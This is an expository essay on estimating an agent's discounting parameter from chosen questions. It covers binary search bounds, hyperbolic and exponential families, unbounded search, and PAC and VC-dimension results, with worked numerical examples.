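# Learning an agent's preference parameter by asking chosen questions

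## Preferences with a hidden parameter, and the questions an analyst can ask

An agent has a choice between $100 this year and $120 next year. Her choice shows whether having the money sooner matters more to her than the extra $20. Economists call this an intertemporal choice, and they usually describe the person making it by a rule that shrinks later payoffs before adding them up. The form of the rule comes from theory, but the rate at which payoffs shrink differs from person to person, and nobody can observe it directly. To predict how the agent will respond to other offers, spread over other years, an analyst has to estimate that rate from her choices, preferably without asking her many questions.

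### Plans, preferences and labels

Most of the terms come from *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018). An option is a plan x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T), which lists one payoff for each of T time periods. With three yearly periods, the two offers above are the plans (100, 0, 0) and (0, 120, 0).

A preference relation is a rule that determines, for every pair of plans, which is at least as good. Formally, it is the set of ordered pairs (x, y) for which the agent finds x at least as good as y. Chase and Prasad also require this set to be measurable, so that the probability that a random pair belongs to it is defined. A preference family is a set of preference relations that share one form and differ only in the value of one or more parameters. The analyst knows the family and is trying to find the agent's preference relation within it.

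It is a substantial assumption that the analyst knows the family, because he has to know exactly how the parameter determines the weight on each period. Chase and Prasad note that if only the agent knew those functions, the analyst would be no better off than if the weights could be any numbers.

For each pair of plans, the analyst gets a label that records the agent's choice. The label is 1 if she chooses the first plan and 0 if she chooses the second. For example, if the pair is (100, 0, 0) and (0, 120, 0) and she waits for the $120, the label is 0. The label doesn't show how close the decision was. Chase and Prasad assume that the agent answers truthfully and without mistakes.

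### Discounted utility and its three standard families

In the discounted utility model the agent gives each period t a weight D(t) between 0 and 1, and the weights fall as t rises. She finds x at least as good as y if and only if

D(1)x₁ + D(2)x₂ + … + D(T)x_T ≥ D(1)y₁ + D(2)y₂ + … + D(T)y_T.

Nobody thinks people do this sum in their heads. Chase and Prasad call the parameters stylized, and defend them by arguing that they often describe behaviour accurately in experiments.

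If the weights may fall in any way whatever, there are T of them to learn. The three families that economists use most cut this down to one or two numbers:

| Family | Weight on period t | $120 in year 2 is at least as good as $100 in year 1 when | $120 in year 3 is at least as good as $100 in year 2 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1 | δ ≥ 5/6 | δ ≥ 5/6 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+αt), with α above 0 | α ≤ 1/4 | α ≤ 1/3 |
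| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 for t = 1, then βδ^(t−1), with β and δ between 0 and 1 | βδ ≥ 5/6 | δ ≥ 5/6 |

An exponential agent with discount factor δ = 0.9 values $100 this year at 0.9 × 100 = 90 and $120 next year at 0.81 × 120 = 97.2, so she waits for the $120. An analyst who sees her wait learns only that δ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83.

The last two columns show how the families differ. Delaying both payments by a year does not change an exponential agent's choice, a property economists call dynamic consistency. Many people, however, are impatient when choosing between today and tomorrow but do not much mind a day's delay a year from now. Hyperbolic discounting allows for this. An agent with α = 0.3 takes the $100 now (76.9 against 75.0) but prefers to wait if both payments are a year later (62.5 against 63.2). Quasi-hyperbolic discounting produces the same reversal with a single extra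 penalty β on everything after the first period. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, the agent takes the $100 now but waits when the choice is between years two and three.

The three forms also have different uses. Chase and Prasad write that climate policy analysts traditionally use exponential discounting, the simplest form, although critics say it fits human behaviour badly. Psychologists and neuroscientists have used the hyperbolic form to study self-control. Phelps and Pollak devised the quasi-hyperbolic form in 1968 to study preferences over generations. In their work, β stood for how much one generation cares about the others, and β = 1 meant perfect altruism.

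### How the analyst gets at the choices

Suppose the agent discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9, and the analyst knows that she discounts exponentially but doesn't know δ. Each offer is a choice between $100 this year and $b next year. She waits whenever b is at least 100/0.9, or about $111.11. This is her indifference point, the payoff at which she values the two options equally, and an analyst who knew it could compute δ. How quickly he can narrow it down depends on who writes the offers.

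At worst, the analyst cannot choose the pairs. They arrive at random from a distribution he does not know, each with its label attached, as if he were reading a record of the agent's past decisions. Learning theorists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning and judge the analyst by his prediction error, the probability that his estimate gets the agent's choice wrong on a fresh pair from the same distribution. Random pairs are wasteful because he could have guessed most of the labels. If the amounts b are spread evenly between $100 and $200, only about one offer in a hundred comes within fifty cents of the indifference point. Wang and Dughmi (2026) quantify this waste in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* for the simple task of locating a threshold between 0 and 1. To come within ε of the threshold, a passive learner needs on the order of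 1/ε labels, while a learner who picks the points needs on the order of log(1/ε).

A stream gives the analyst a little control, because the same random pairs arrive without labels and he decides whether to ask for each one's label. Effort is now measured by label complexity, the number of labels he needs to reach a stated accuracy, and unlabeled pairs don't count. Once he has seen the agent wait for $120, he can skip the label for an offer of $150, since she would certainly wait for that too.

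With a fixed pool, he sees the whole batch of unlabelled pairs at once and may ask about them in any order, but he can't ask about any other pair. If the amounts in the batch are $104, $109, $118 and $140, the most he can learn is that she turns down $109 and accepts $118, which puts δ somewhere between 0.85 and 0.92.

A membership query removes that limit. The analyst can choose any pair, such as $100 now against $111.50 next year, and the agent labels it. He can also wait for each answer before writing the next question. The name comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), in which a learner tries to identify an unknown set and may ask whether any given element belongs to it. In one example, the set contains every ordered pair of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. If the learner asks about a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the answer is "no". For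 preferences, the unknown set is the preference relation itself, and the question is whether the pair (x, y) belongs to it, as *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) explains.

For a simple threshold, choosing questions from a large enough pool works nearly as well as composing them freely, but Wang and Dughmi show that this already fails for points in a plane with a straight line dividing the two labels. A learner with a pool may need on the order of 1/ε labels, because the points can lie along a curve where a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The learner then has to check them more or less one by one. A learner who may also ask about points off the curve needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels.

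An old practical objection to letting the learner compose questions freely is that it may compose ones nobody can judge. In Angluin's example, an expert could classify X-rays of possible tumours, but a program would have trouble producing artificial X-rays with just the features needed for its question. Sums of money to be paid on given dates are much easier to make up. Chase and Prasad consider membership queries the right model for learning economic parameters, partly because they match an experiment in which analyst and agent sit down together and each question depends on the earlier answers.

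Two further kinds of question require more from the agent. In a value query, the analyst names one option and the agent replies with a number for what it is worth to her. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, observe that two such replies always yield a label, since the analyst can see which number is larger. The numbers can also reveal δ. If the agent could report 90 for the first plan and 97.2 for the second, their ratio would be 1.08, which under exponential discounting must equal 1.2 × δ, so δ would be 0.9. But she would have to be able to put a number on her own discounted utility, and Alanazi and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer. The literature on auctions uses these terms differently. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query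 Learning*, use both "membership query" and "value query" to mean a request for the amount a bidder would pay for a bundle of goods.

In an equivalence query, the analyst proposes a complete preference relation and asks whether it is hers. She either agrees or gives a counterexample, a pair that the proposal ranks incorrectly. If he proposed δ = 0.8, she could give the original offer as a counterexample, since an agent with that discount factor would take the $100 and she prefers to wait.

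Researchers disagree about whether equivalence queries can be used with people. Koriche and Zanuttini think a system can simulate them by predicting what a user will choose, keeping its hypothesis as long as the predictions hold, and treating each mistake as a counterexample. Alanazi and colleagues doubt this. They argue that a shop's software tries to find the product a customer likes best and has no reason to guess her preference between two arbitrary ones. In the only working cases they know of, a program answers the queries. Their doubt seems right for the agent in the example, who can choose between two sums of money but can't tell whether 0.8 is her discount factor. For cases where no expert could be expected to answer correctly, Angluin suggested replacing the query with a test on randomly drawn examples and accepting the hypothesis if none of them contradicts it, which returns the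 analyst to random labelled pairs.

### From query learning to choice over time

Angluin mostly studied exact identification of sets from a finite or countable list. A discount factor can be any number between 0 and 1, and n yes-or-no answers can separate at most 2^n cases, so here the analyst can only estimate it to within some distance ε of the true value. The parameter error is the distance between the estimate and the true value. Defining it doesn't require a distribution over pairs, which suits an analyst who writes all the pairs himself.

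Research on whether economic choices can be learned began separately, with random examples. Kalai (2001), in *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, considered an agent who picks one item from each set of alternatives, and called her rational if some fixed ranking explains all the picks. In the journal version, Kalai (2003) proved that, with N alternatives, a number of examples proportional to N is enough to learn such behaviour. Beigman and Vohra studied shoppers with a budget. According to Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, they found that no finite number of observed purchases is enough if one assumes only that the shopper's utility function is monotone and concave. Later authors therefore worked with narrower classes of utility function. Balcan and colleagues also let the learner set the prices and the budget and observe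 what the buyer chooses. This resembles a membership query, except that the answer is a bundle of goods.

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, extended the question to preference relations and choices between two options, the form it takes here. Their options were bets whose payoffs depend on an uncertain state of the world. They found that an analyst can learn expected-utility preferences from fairly small samples. For the more permissive max–min theory, in which the agent judges each bet by the worst of several probability distributions, no sample is large enough if there are three or more states.

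Chase and Prasad knew an earlier version of that work and adopted most of its definitions, replacing states of the world with periods of time. As far as they could tell, nobody had yet asked how learnable intertemporal choice was. They also found little theory on membership queries for infinite families, and Wang and Dughmi still describe that theory as much less developed than the theory of pools. In the conference version of their paper, Chase and Prasad (2019) treat the problem as designing a good procedure for the particular family. They expect the bounds not to depend on general measures of complexity such as the VC dimension, the largest number of pairs on which a family can produce every pattern of labels. Their Proposition 3.6 covers families with a single parameter. It requires that, for some two periods, the ratio of the weights stays bounded and changes appreciably whenever the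 parameter does. An analyst can then find the parameter to within ε using a number of membership queries that grows only as log(1/ε), however many periods the plans span.

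## Finding one parameter by binary search

Proposition 3.6 concerns a family of preferences with a single parameter δ. The agent's weight on period t is g_t(δ), and the analyst knows the functions g₁, …, g_T. As in the discounted utility model, the agent compares plans by their weighted sums.

Under exponential discounting, g_t(δ) = δ^t, where δ is the discount factor. In other families, δ stands for whichever parameter the analyst is trying to find.

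The conditions involve only two of the periods, here called s and t, and the ratio of the weights on them, r(δ) = g_s(δ)/g_t(δ). The ratio is an exchange rate. To an agent with parameter δ, one dollar in period s is worth r(δ) dollars in period t. Chase and Prasad assume that for some choice of s and t

1. the ratio is bounded, so that M, the supremum of r(δ) over all values the parameter can take, is finite;
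2. the ratio is inverse-Lipschitz in the parameter, so that for some constant C and any two parameter values δ and δ′, |δ − δ′| ≤ C × |r(δ) − r(δ′)|.

The proposition states that an algorithm can then estimate the true parameter to within any ε > 0 using O(log 1/ε) membership queries. That is, the number of queries is at most a fixed multiple of log(1/ε) once ε is small enough.

Under the first condition, no agent in the family values a dollar in period s at more than M dollars in period t, so the analyst starts out knowing the largest amount he will ever have to offer. The second condition lets him infer the parameter from the exchange rate. It is an inverse Lipschitz condition, which sets a minimum on how fast the rate changes with the parameter, whereas an ordinary Lipschitz condition would set a maximum. If C is 5 and two agents have exchange rates within 0.001 of each other, their parameters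 are within 0.005 of each other. The condition therefore excludes families in which two agents with different parameters have the same exchange rate. It also excludes those in which the rate hardly changes over some range of the parameter, because a tiny error in the rate could then mean a large error in the parameter.

### The algorithm and its proof

The analyst fixes any positive amount ρ and repeatedly asks whether the agent would rather have ρ in period s or b in period t, changing only b. The agent is indifferent when g_t(δ)b = g_s(δ)ρ, which happens at b* = ρ × r(δ). She chooses ρ when b is smaller than b* and b when it is larger. Her answer switches exactly once as b rises, so the analyst can use binary search to locate b*.

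1. The analyst starts with the interval from 0 to Mρ.
2. He offers the midpoint of the interval as b. If the agent chooses b, he discards the upper half of the interval. If she chooses ρ, he discards the lower half.
3. He repeats this until the interval is no longer than 2ρε/C, and takes its midpoint b̂ as his estimate of the indifference point.
4. He computes the parameter δ̂ for which r(δ̂) = b̂/ρ, and reports it.

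Chase and Prasad describe the search over a finite grid of amounts, fine enough that every possible indifference point lies close to a grid point. This is equivalent to halving the interval.

To see that the estimate is good enough, note first that b* lies in the starting interval. The weights are positive, so r(δ) is between 0 and M, and b* is between 0 and Mρ. A truthful answer never throws away the half that contains b*. If an offer happens to equal b* exactly, she may answer either way, because b* is an endpoint of both halves. When the search stops, b* and b̂ lie in the same interval of length at most 2ρε/C, and b̂ is its midpoint, so they differ by at most ρε/C. Then

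|δ − δ̂| ≤ C × |r(δ) − r(δ̂)| = C × |b*/ρ − b̂/ρ| ≤ C × (ρε/C)/ρ = ε.

The first inequality is the inverse-Lipschitz condition. The equality holds because r(δ) = b*/ρ by the definition of the indifference point and r(δ̂) = b̂/ρ by step 4. The second inequality uses the bound on the distance between b* and b̂.

Step 4 assumes that some parameter has exactly the ratio b̂/ρ, but near the ends of the range there may be none. The analyst can then use the nearest ratio that the family does produce. If the possible ratios fill an interval, this ratio is no further from the true one than b̂/ρ is, so the guarantee still holds. One line of the proof in the 2018 preprint mistakenly has the analyst search from ρ to Mρ. Under exponential discounting M can equal 1, which would shrink that interval to the single amount ρ. Chase and Prasad give the range as 0 to Mρ in the conference version.

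The number of questions follows from the lengths. The interval starts at Mρ and after k answers has length Mρ/2^k. This is at most 2ρε/C as soon as

k ≥ log₂(MC/(2ε)).

The amount ρ cancels, so the size of the stakes does not affect the speed of the search. The number of periods T does not appear in the bound because every offer pays in only two of them. M and C remain. The conference version of the paper includes them in its bound, O(log(MC/ε)) (Proposition 9), while the preprint gives O(log 1/ε). Both are correct because log(MC/ε) is log(1/ε) plus log(MC), and log(MC) is constant for a fixed family. The longer form is more useful for planning an experiment, since log(MC) is zero for exponential discounting but accounts for more than half of the questions in one of the hyperbolic cases below.

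### An agent with a discount factor of 0.83

Suppose the agent discounts exponentially with δ = 0.83. The analyst fixes $100 in period 2 and asks whether the agent prefers that to b dollars in period 1. The ratio of the period-2 weight to the period-1 weight is δ²/δ = δ. Its supremum is 1, and C is also 1 because the ratio is the parameter itself. The agent is indifferent at b = 83, and dividing any bounds on this indifference point by 100 gives bounds on δ.

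| Question | b offered in period 1 | Her choice | δ lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $100 in period 2 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | $75 | $100 in period 2 | 0.75 and 1 |
| 3 | $87.50 | b in period 1 | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 4 | $81.25 | $100 in period 2 | 0.8125 and 0.875 |
| 5 | $84.375 | b in period 1 | 0.8125 and 0.84375 |
| 6 | $82.8125 | $100 in period 2 | 0.828125 and 0.84375 |
| 7 | $83.59375 | b in period 1 | 0.828125 and 0.8359375 |

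After six answers the interval is 1/64 wide, so its midpoint is always within 1/128, or about 0.008, of the true value. For this agent the midpoint is 0.836 and the error is 0.006. After the seventh answer the midpoint is 0.832 and the error is 0.002. Two more questions, at about $83.20 and $83.01, bring the maximum error below 0.001.

The analyst cannot pay exactly $83.59375, but ρ is arbitrary, so the analyst can choose a value that avoids fractions of a cent. With $128 in period 2, the amounts in the same seven questions are $64, $96, $112, $104, $108, $106 and $107.

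The questions also get harder. In the first, she compares $50 with something worth $83 to her. By the ninth, the two options differ by less than a cent. Binary search converges on the offers a real person would be least sure about, but the proof assumes that she always answers correctly.

*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) applies the same search to risk attitudes. The search takes O(log 1/ε) questions to find the sure payment that a person values as much as a given gamble.

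### Why no analyst can manage with fewer questions

For exponential discounting, no procedure can guarantee the same accuracy as binary search with fewer questions. Each question has two possible answers, so a procedure that asks k questions can receive at most 2^k different sequences of answers and therefore report at most 2^k different estimates. This holds even if later questions depend on earlier answers, because each run still ends with one of these sequences.

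An estimate is within ε of the true discount factor only if the true value lies in the interval of length 2ε around it. Together, then, 2^k estimates can serve at most a length of 2^k × 2ε. The discount factor may be anywhere between 0 and 1, so this length has to be at least 1. Otherwise there are discount factors for which the procedure has no good enough estimate. Hence

k ≥ log₂(1/(2ε)).

For ε = 0.01 the right-hand side is log₂ 50, or about 5.6, so the analyst needs at least 6 questions. For ε = 0.001 it is log₂ 500, or just under 9, so he needs at least 9. The binary search uses exactly this many questions in each case, since M and C are both 1. An extra decimal place adds log₂ 10 questions, or between three and four.

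Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) proved the general form of this result in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*. They define N(ε) as the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover every possibility. In the unit interval, a ball is a stretch of length 2ε, so N(ε) is about 1/(2ε). A learner that must always succeed needs log₂ N(ε) questions, rounded up, and that many are enough. Their proof uses the same counting argument, and the result holds for any measure of distance.

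The theorem allows the learner to ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the second decimal of the agent's discount factor is odd. This freedom doesn't reduce the number of questions needed in the worst case. A choice between two sums of money is as informative as any question with two possible answers, and the agent can make it without having heard of a discount factor.

Allowing occasional failure also barely reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose the analyst may randomize his choice of questions and only has to succeed with probability 1 − η. The 2^k estimates must then cover at least a fraction 1 − η of the unit interval on average, so k must be at least log₂((1 − η)/(2ε)). For ε = 0.01, allowing him to be wrong half the time lowers the requirement only from 6 questions to 5. Kulkarni and colleagues note the same weak dependence on the failure probability in general.

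Choosing each offer after seeing the previous answer helps far more. An analyst who had to fix all his offers of "$100 in period 2 or b in period 1" in advance would divide the unit interval into only one more piece than he has offers, so he would need 49 offers to make every piece at most 0.02 long.

Two recent papers also use binary search and need a similar number of questions. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) considers people who must approve a random mixture of options, such as a rule that sends some requests to one version of an AI system and the rest to another. Each person only accepts or rejects a proposed mixture. As the mixture shifts along a line from an option she rejects to one she accepts, her answer changes exactly once, at what the paper calls the turning point. Searching along several such lines recovers the whole boundary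 between what she accepts and rejects, using on the order of m log(1/ε) questions for m options.

There, ε is the precision of the numbers that describe the agent. Choo and colleagues assume these numbers are whole multiples of ε, so that a finite number of answers can determine the boundary exactly.

Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, show that learning the boundary requires on the order of m log(1/ε) questions. Each question has only two answers, and the number of people with different boundaries is (1/ε) raised to a power proportional to m. A discount factor is one unknown number, so on the order of log(1/ε) questions are enough to find it. Families with two parameters need more than a repetition of this search, because a single exchange rate cannot in general determine both parameters.

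### Choosing the two periods

The proposition requires a suitable pair of periods, and a poor choice can violate either condition. The previous section used offers of $100 this year against $b next year, so in the proof's notation s = 1, t = 2, and the ratio is δ/δ² = 1/δ. The agent with δ = 0.9 is indifferent at $111.11, one with δ = 0.1 at $1,000, and one with δ = 0.001 at $100,000. Since δ can be arbitrarily close to 0, M is infinite and the analyst has no upper bound for the search.

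The inverse-Lipschitz condition holds in this order with C = 1, because the difference between 1/δ and 1/δ′ is |δ − δ′|/(δδ′), which is at least |δ − δ′| when both factors are below 1. Only the ceiling M is missing. If the analyst is sure that δ is at least 0.5, then M = 2 and he can use this order. Otherwise he should fix the later payment and vary the earlier one, as in the table, because no exponential agent will need more than $100 now to give up $100 later.

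A longer gap between the payments causes the opposite problem. With $100 in period 3 against b in period 1, the ratio is δ², which never exceeds 1 but barely changes with δ when δ is near zero. Agents with δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.02 have indifference points of 1 cent and 4 cents. These differences shrink further as δ approaches zero, so no finite C works. With a lower limit d on δ, C would be 1/(2d). For exponential discounting, the natural choice is therefore to use adjacent periods and fix the later payment, which requires no prior knowledge of δ.

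### The hyperbolic exception

Hyperbolic discounting does not satisfy the two conditions as Chase and Prasad define the family, with α allowed to be any positive number. They write in both versions of their paper that it, too, satisfies them.

Take periods 1 and 2 again, with $100 in period 1 and b in period 2. The weights are 1/(1+α) and 1/(1+2α), and their ratio is

r(α) = (1+2α)/(1+α) = 2 − 1/(1+α).

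The ratio rises from 1 towards 2, so it is bounded, and M = 2. For two agents with parameters α and α′ the difference between the ratios is

|r(α) − r(α′)| = |α − α′|/((1+α)(1+α′)).

The inverse-Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least (1+α)(1+α′) for every pair of agents, and this product grows without limit as α and α′ increase. Very impatient hyperbolic agents are almost impossible to tell apart with such offers. For $100, the indifference points of agents with α = 0.01 and α = 0.02 are 97 cents apart, while those of agents with α = 9.99 and α = 10 are less than one cent apart.

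Choosing a different pair of periods doesn't fix this. If a family satisfies both conditions, its ratios all lie between 0 and M, so any two ratios differ by at most M. By the second condition, any two parameters then differ by at most MC. Both conditions can therefore hold only if the parameter's range is bounded, but a parameter that can be any positive number has an unbounded range.

No procedure with a fixed number of yes-or-no questions can guarantee a given absolute accuracy for every hyperbolic agent, however the analyst words the questions. The counting argument for δ also applies to α. With k questions, a procedure can produce at most 2^k estimates, and each is within ε of the true value only on an interval of length 2ε. Finitely many such intervals can't cover the possible values of α, because their range is infinitely long.

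The simplest remedy is to assume an upper bound on α. If the analyst knows that α is at most A, the constant is C = (1+A)², the largest ratio is M = (1+2A)/(1+A), and MC = (1+A)(1+2A). For A = 10, C is 121, M is about 1.91 and MC is 231. Finding α to within 0.01 then takes log₂(231/0.02) questions, which rounds up to 14. An exponential discount factor took 6 questions at the same accuracy, and the other 8 are due to the log(MC) term.

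Fixing the earlier payment is better here, unlike in the exponential case. If the later payment is fixed instead, the ratio is (1+α)/(1+2α). M then falls to 1, but C rises to (1+2A)² = 441, and the algorithm needs 15 questions.

Some of the 14 questions are wasted. The first offers $95.45 next year against $100 this year, and no agent who discounts at all would accept it. Starting the search at $100 instead of zero saves one question. More are wasted because the search halves the interval of dollars, while the analyst wants to estimate α. Halfway between $100 and $190.91 is $145.45, where an agent is indifferent if her α is 0.83. That question therefore splits the range of α into pieces of length 0.83 and 9.17. If her α is small, the search will locate it much more precisely than required.

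He does better if he halves the interval of α and calculates the offer that tests the midpoint. The first midpoint is 5, and an agent with α = 5 is indifferent when the offer is $100 × 11/6, or $183.33. If she waits for that amount, α is at most 5, and the next question tests 2.5. Nine questions reduce an interval of length 10 to less than 0.02, and by the counting argument no procedure can do it in fewer.

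Neither M nor C appears in this count. Perfectly accurate answers are enough as long as the parameter has a bounded range and the ratio rises or falls steadily with it, so the inverse-Lipschitz condition is sufficient but not necessary for a logarithmic number of questions. C still determines how close together the offers must be. For an agent with α near 10, the last interval corresponds to less than two cents on $100, and she has to choose correctly between offers that close. Larger sums would widen the gap in dollars, but not as a proportion of the sums.

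### Searching on a logarithmic scale

A discount rate α of 10 seldom needs to be known to the same accuracy of 0.01 as a rate of 0.1. The analyst can search for λ = ln(1+α) instead of α to get the same proportional accuracy in 1+α across the whole range. An error of 0.01 in λ changes 1+α, and hence the weight 1/(1+α) that the agent puts on the first period, by about 1 percent. This corresponds to an error in α of about 0.01 when α is close to zero and about 0.11 when α is close to 10.

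In terms of λ, the ratio is 2 − e^(−λ), and with the same cap its inverse-Lipschitz constant is 1+A instead of (1+A)². For A = 10, the constant falls from 121 to 11. λ ranges only from 0 to ln 11, or about 2.4, so 7 questions are enough if the analyst halves the interval of λ each time. The first question tests α = 2.32 with an offer of $169.85. Even at the impatient end, the offers at the two ends of the last interval now differ by 17 cents on $100, about ten times as much as before.

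On the logarithmic scale, a generous cap also adds few questions. If the analyst raises A from 10 to 1,000 to be safe, the search grows from 7 questions to 9, compared with 9 to 16 when searching on α itself.

Researchers already measure people's discounting this way. In *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population*, participants answered five questions, each a choice between 50,000 yen now and 100,000 yen later, with only the delay adjusted between questions. The first delay was three weeks, and the possible later delays included one day and two years. A hyperbolic agent who does not discount the present is indifferent between the two sums when the delay halves the value of the larger one, so her discount rate is the reciprocal of that delay.

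Five answers can distinguish at most 32 rates. A two-year delay corresponds to a rate about 730 times smaller than a one-day delay does, so if the 32 rates were evenly spaced across that range, almost none would be at the patient end. The researchers took logarithms of the estimated rates before analysing them because a few participants with very high rates would otherwise skew the distribution.

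### Searching without a cap

If the analyst has no cap he trusts, he can let the number of questions depend on the agent. *An Almost Optimal Algorithm for Unbounded Searching* (Bentley and Yao, 1975) shows how to find an unknown positive whole number n with no upper limit, using only questions of the form "is n at most j?". The basic method tests 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, roughly doubling each time, until the answer is yes, then runs an ordinary binary search between the last two numbers tested. This takes 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 questions in total, where the brackets mean rounding down.

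To find α to within 0.01 this way, the analyst divides the positive numbers into cells of length 0.02 and looks for the cell that contains α. For an agent with α = 0.25, this is the thirteenth cell. In the doubling phase, he tests α = 0.02, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.30 by offering her $101.96, $105.66, $112.28 and $123.08 next year against $100 this year. She is indifferent at $120, so she turns down the first three offers and accepts the fourth. That leaves eight cells, and he finds the right one with three more questions, for a total of seven.

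An agent with α just below 10 is in the five-hundredth cell, and finding that cell takes 17 questions, compared with 9 if the analyst had known the cap. Bentley and Yao shorten the doubling phase by searching for its end point in the same way, which would reduce the count to 15. They also proved that, without a cap, no method can keep the number of questions down to log₂ n for every n.

A good guess can partly replace a cap. The algorithm of Choo and colleagues starts from a predicted mixture and searches for the turning points near it, so the number of questions depends on how far off the prediction was. Similarly, an analyst who has reason to expect α to be about 0.25 can start there and move outward, doubling his step each time, until the answer changes. A poor guess requires more questions but does not make the final estimate less accurate.

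## How many labels are needed when the analyst does not write the questions

Binary search works because the analyst designs every offer. If the pairs come from a record or a stream instead, the number of labels he needs depends on how varied the preferences in the family are. For discounting, this means the number of labels again depends on the number of periods T.

### Labels on random pairs

A family is PAC learnable if, for every ε and η above zero, there is a number m such that m independent random pairs with their labels keep the analyst's prediction error to at most ε with probability at least 1 − η. The same m must work for every agent in the family and every distribution. The definition allows an error of ε because the sample may miss rare pairs, and a failure probability of η because the sample may be unrepresentative.

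Even a very simple family requires on the order of 1/ε labels. Suppose two agents agree on every pair except a few rare ones, which together turn up with probability just above ε. The analyst can't tell the agents apart until he sees a rare pair, and if he guesses wrong, his prediction error exceeds ε. The chance that m random pairs include no rare one is about (1 − ε)^m. The resulting lower bound is ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/η), which Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, credits to Blumer and colleagues. When ε and η are both 0.01, the bound is 456 labels.

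A more varied family needs more labels, and the VC dimension measures this variety. For example, suppose agents discount exponentially over three periods and choose between two plans in each of two pairs, A and B. In both pairs, the first plan pays $100 in period 2. The second plan pays $18.75 in period 1 and $100 in period 3 in pair A, and $50 in period 1 in pair B. An agent chooses the first plan in pair A if her discount factor is between 0.25 and 0.75, and in pair B if it is at least 0.5.

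| Discount factor δ | Label on pair A | Label on pair B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The family shatters the two pairs, meaning that all four patterns of labels occur, so the answer to one pair never determines the answer to the other. A family's VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of pairs it shatters, and the family is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite.

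The number of labels needed is of order (1/ε)(d + log(1/η)). It depends on the dimension d because a distribution can spread a small probability, proportional to ε, over the pairs in a shattered set. The analyst can't infer the labels of unseen pairs in this set from the labels he has seen, so he has to wait until a good share of these rare pairs have appeared. For ε up to 1/8 and η up to 1/100, this gives a lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) labels.

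An analyst can come close to the optimal number of labels by reporting any member of the family that agrees with all of them. The classic guarantee for this method is of order (1/ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/η)). Hanneke removed the log(1/ε) factor with a learner that fits many candidates to overlapping parts of the sample and predicts by majority vote. This method predicts choices well but is a poor way to learn a discount factor, because the majority may not behave like any single agent. For example, over three periods, three exponential discounters can rank three plans so that a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

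All of these bounds assume that some member of the family fits every answer. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) considers labels that follow a fixed rule outside the family, so the learner can only hope for an error rate within ε of the best member's. According to an earlier result that the paper builds on, this takes at least on the order of 1/ε² labels if two members can disagree on infinitely many examples, as any two discount factors do.

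### Weights that may fall in any way

Suppose the analyst knows only that the agent's weights fall over time. For each year i from 1 to T − 1, let one pair consist of $95 in year i and $100 in year i + 1. She takes the $95 if her weight falls by 5 percent or more between the two years, and waits otherwise. The percentage fall in one year doesn't restrict the fall in any other, so all 2^(T−1) patterns of answers are possible. Chase and Prasad use this construction in their Proposition 3.1 to show that the VC dimension is at least T − 1.

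They take an upper bound of T + 1 from Basu and Echenique's result for a broader family, but for falling weights the VC dimension is exactly T − 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choices, so the analyst can scale them to add up to 1, which leaves T − 1 free numbers. Each pair then divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary. Two points cut a line into three pieces, three lines cut a plane into at most seven, and in general T flat boundaries cut a space of T − 1 dimensions into at most 2^T − 1 regions. T pairs would need 2^T regions to show every pattern of choices, so the VC dimension must be less than T.

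With 100 periods, then, the dimension is 99. An analyst who assumes only impatience has to learn about each year more or less separately.

### Weights that depend on one parameter

The dimension falls sharply if the weights are known polynomials in a single parameter. Chase and Prasad prove this by counting how often labels can change as the parameter rises.

For any pair of plans x and y, let fₜ be the payoff of x minus the payoff of y in period t. An exponential agent chooses x if f₁δ + f₂δ² + … + f_Tδ^T is at least zero. Dividing by δ, which is positive, leaves a polynomial of degree at most T − 1 with the same sign. Her label on this pair can change only at a root of this polynomial, and it has at most T − 1 of them.

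With n pairs, the labels change at most n(T − 1) times in total as δ goes from 0 to 1, so the agent's answers can show at most n(T − 1) + 1 different patterns. To shatter the n pairs the family has to produce all 2^n patterns. Hence

2^n ≤ n(T − 1) + 1.

For T = 100, the inequality holds for nine pairs (512 < 892) but fails for ten (1,024 > 991). The VC dimension is therefore at most 9, compared with 99 for unrestricted falling weights.

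Hyperbolic discounting has the same limit, although its weights 1/(1+αt) are not polynomials. Multiplying all of them by the positive product (1+α)(1+2α)…(1+Tα) changes no choices and turns each weight into a polynomial of degree T − 1 in α.

The proof of a matching lower bound, Theorem 3.3, uses a path through the corners of a cube. The 2^n patterns of labels are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and an edge joins any two patterns that differ in a single label. A path along the edges can visit every corner exactly once. For n = 2, one such path is 00, 10, 11, 01, the sequence in the table above.

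To turn the path into pairs of plans, we place its steps in order at points between 0 and 1. We then give each pair a polynomial whose roots are the points where that pair's label has to change. In the example, the roots are 0.25 and 0.75 for pair A and 0.5 for pair B. The coefficients of each polynomial define the pair by giving the differences in payoffs between its two plans. As δ rises, the agent's answers follow the path and produce every pattern.

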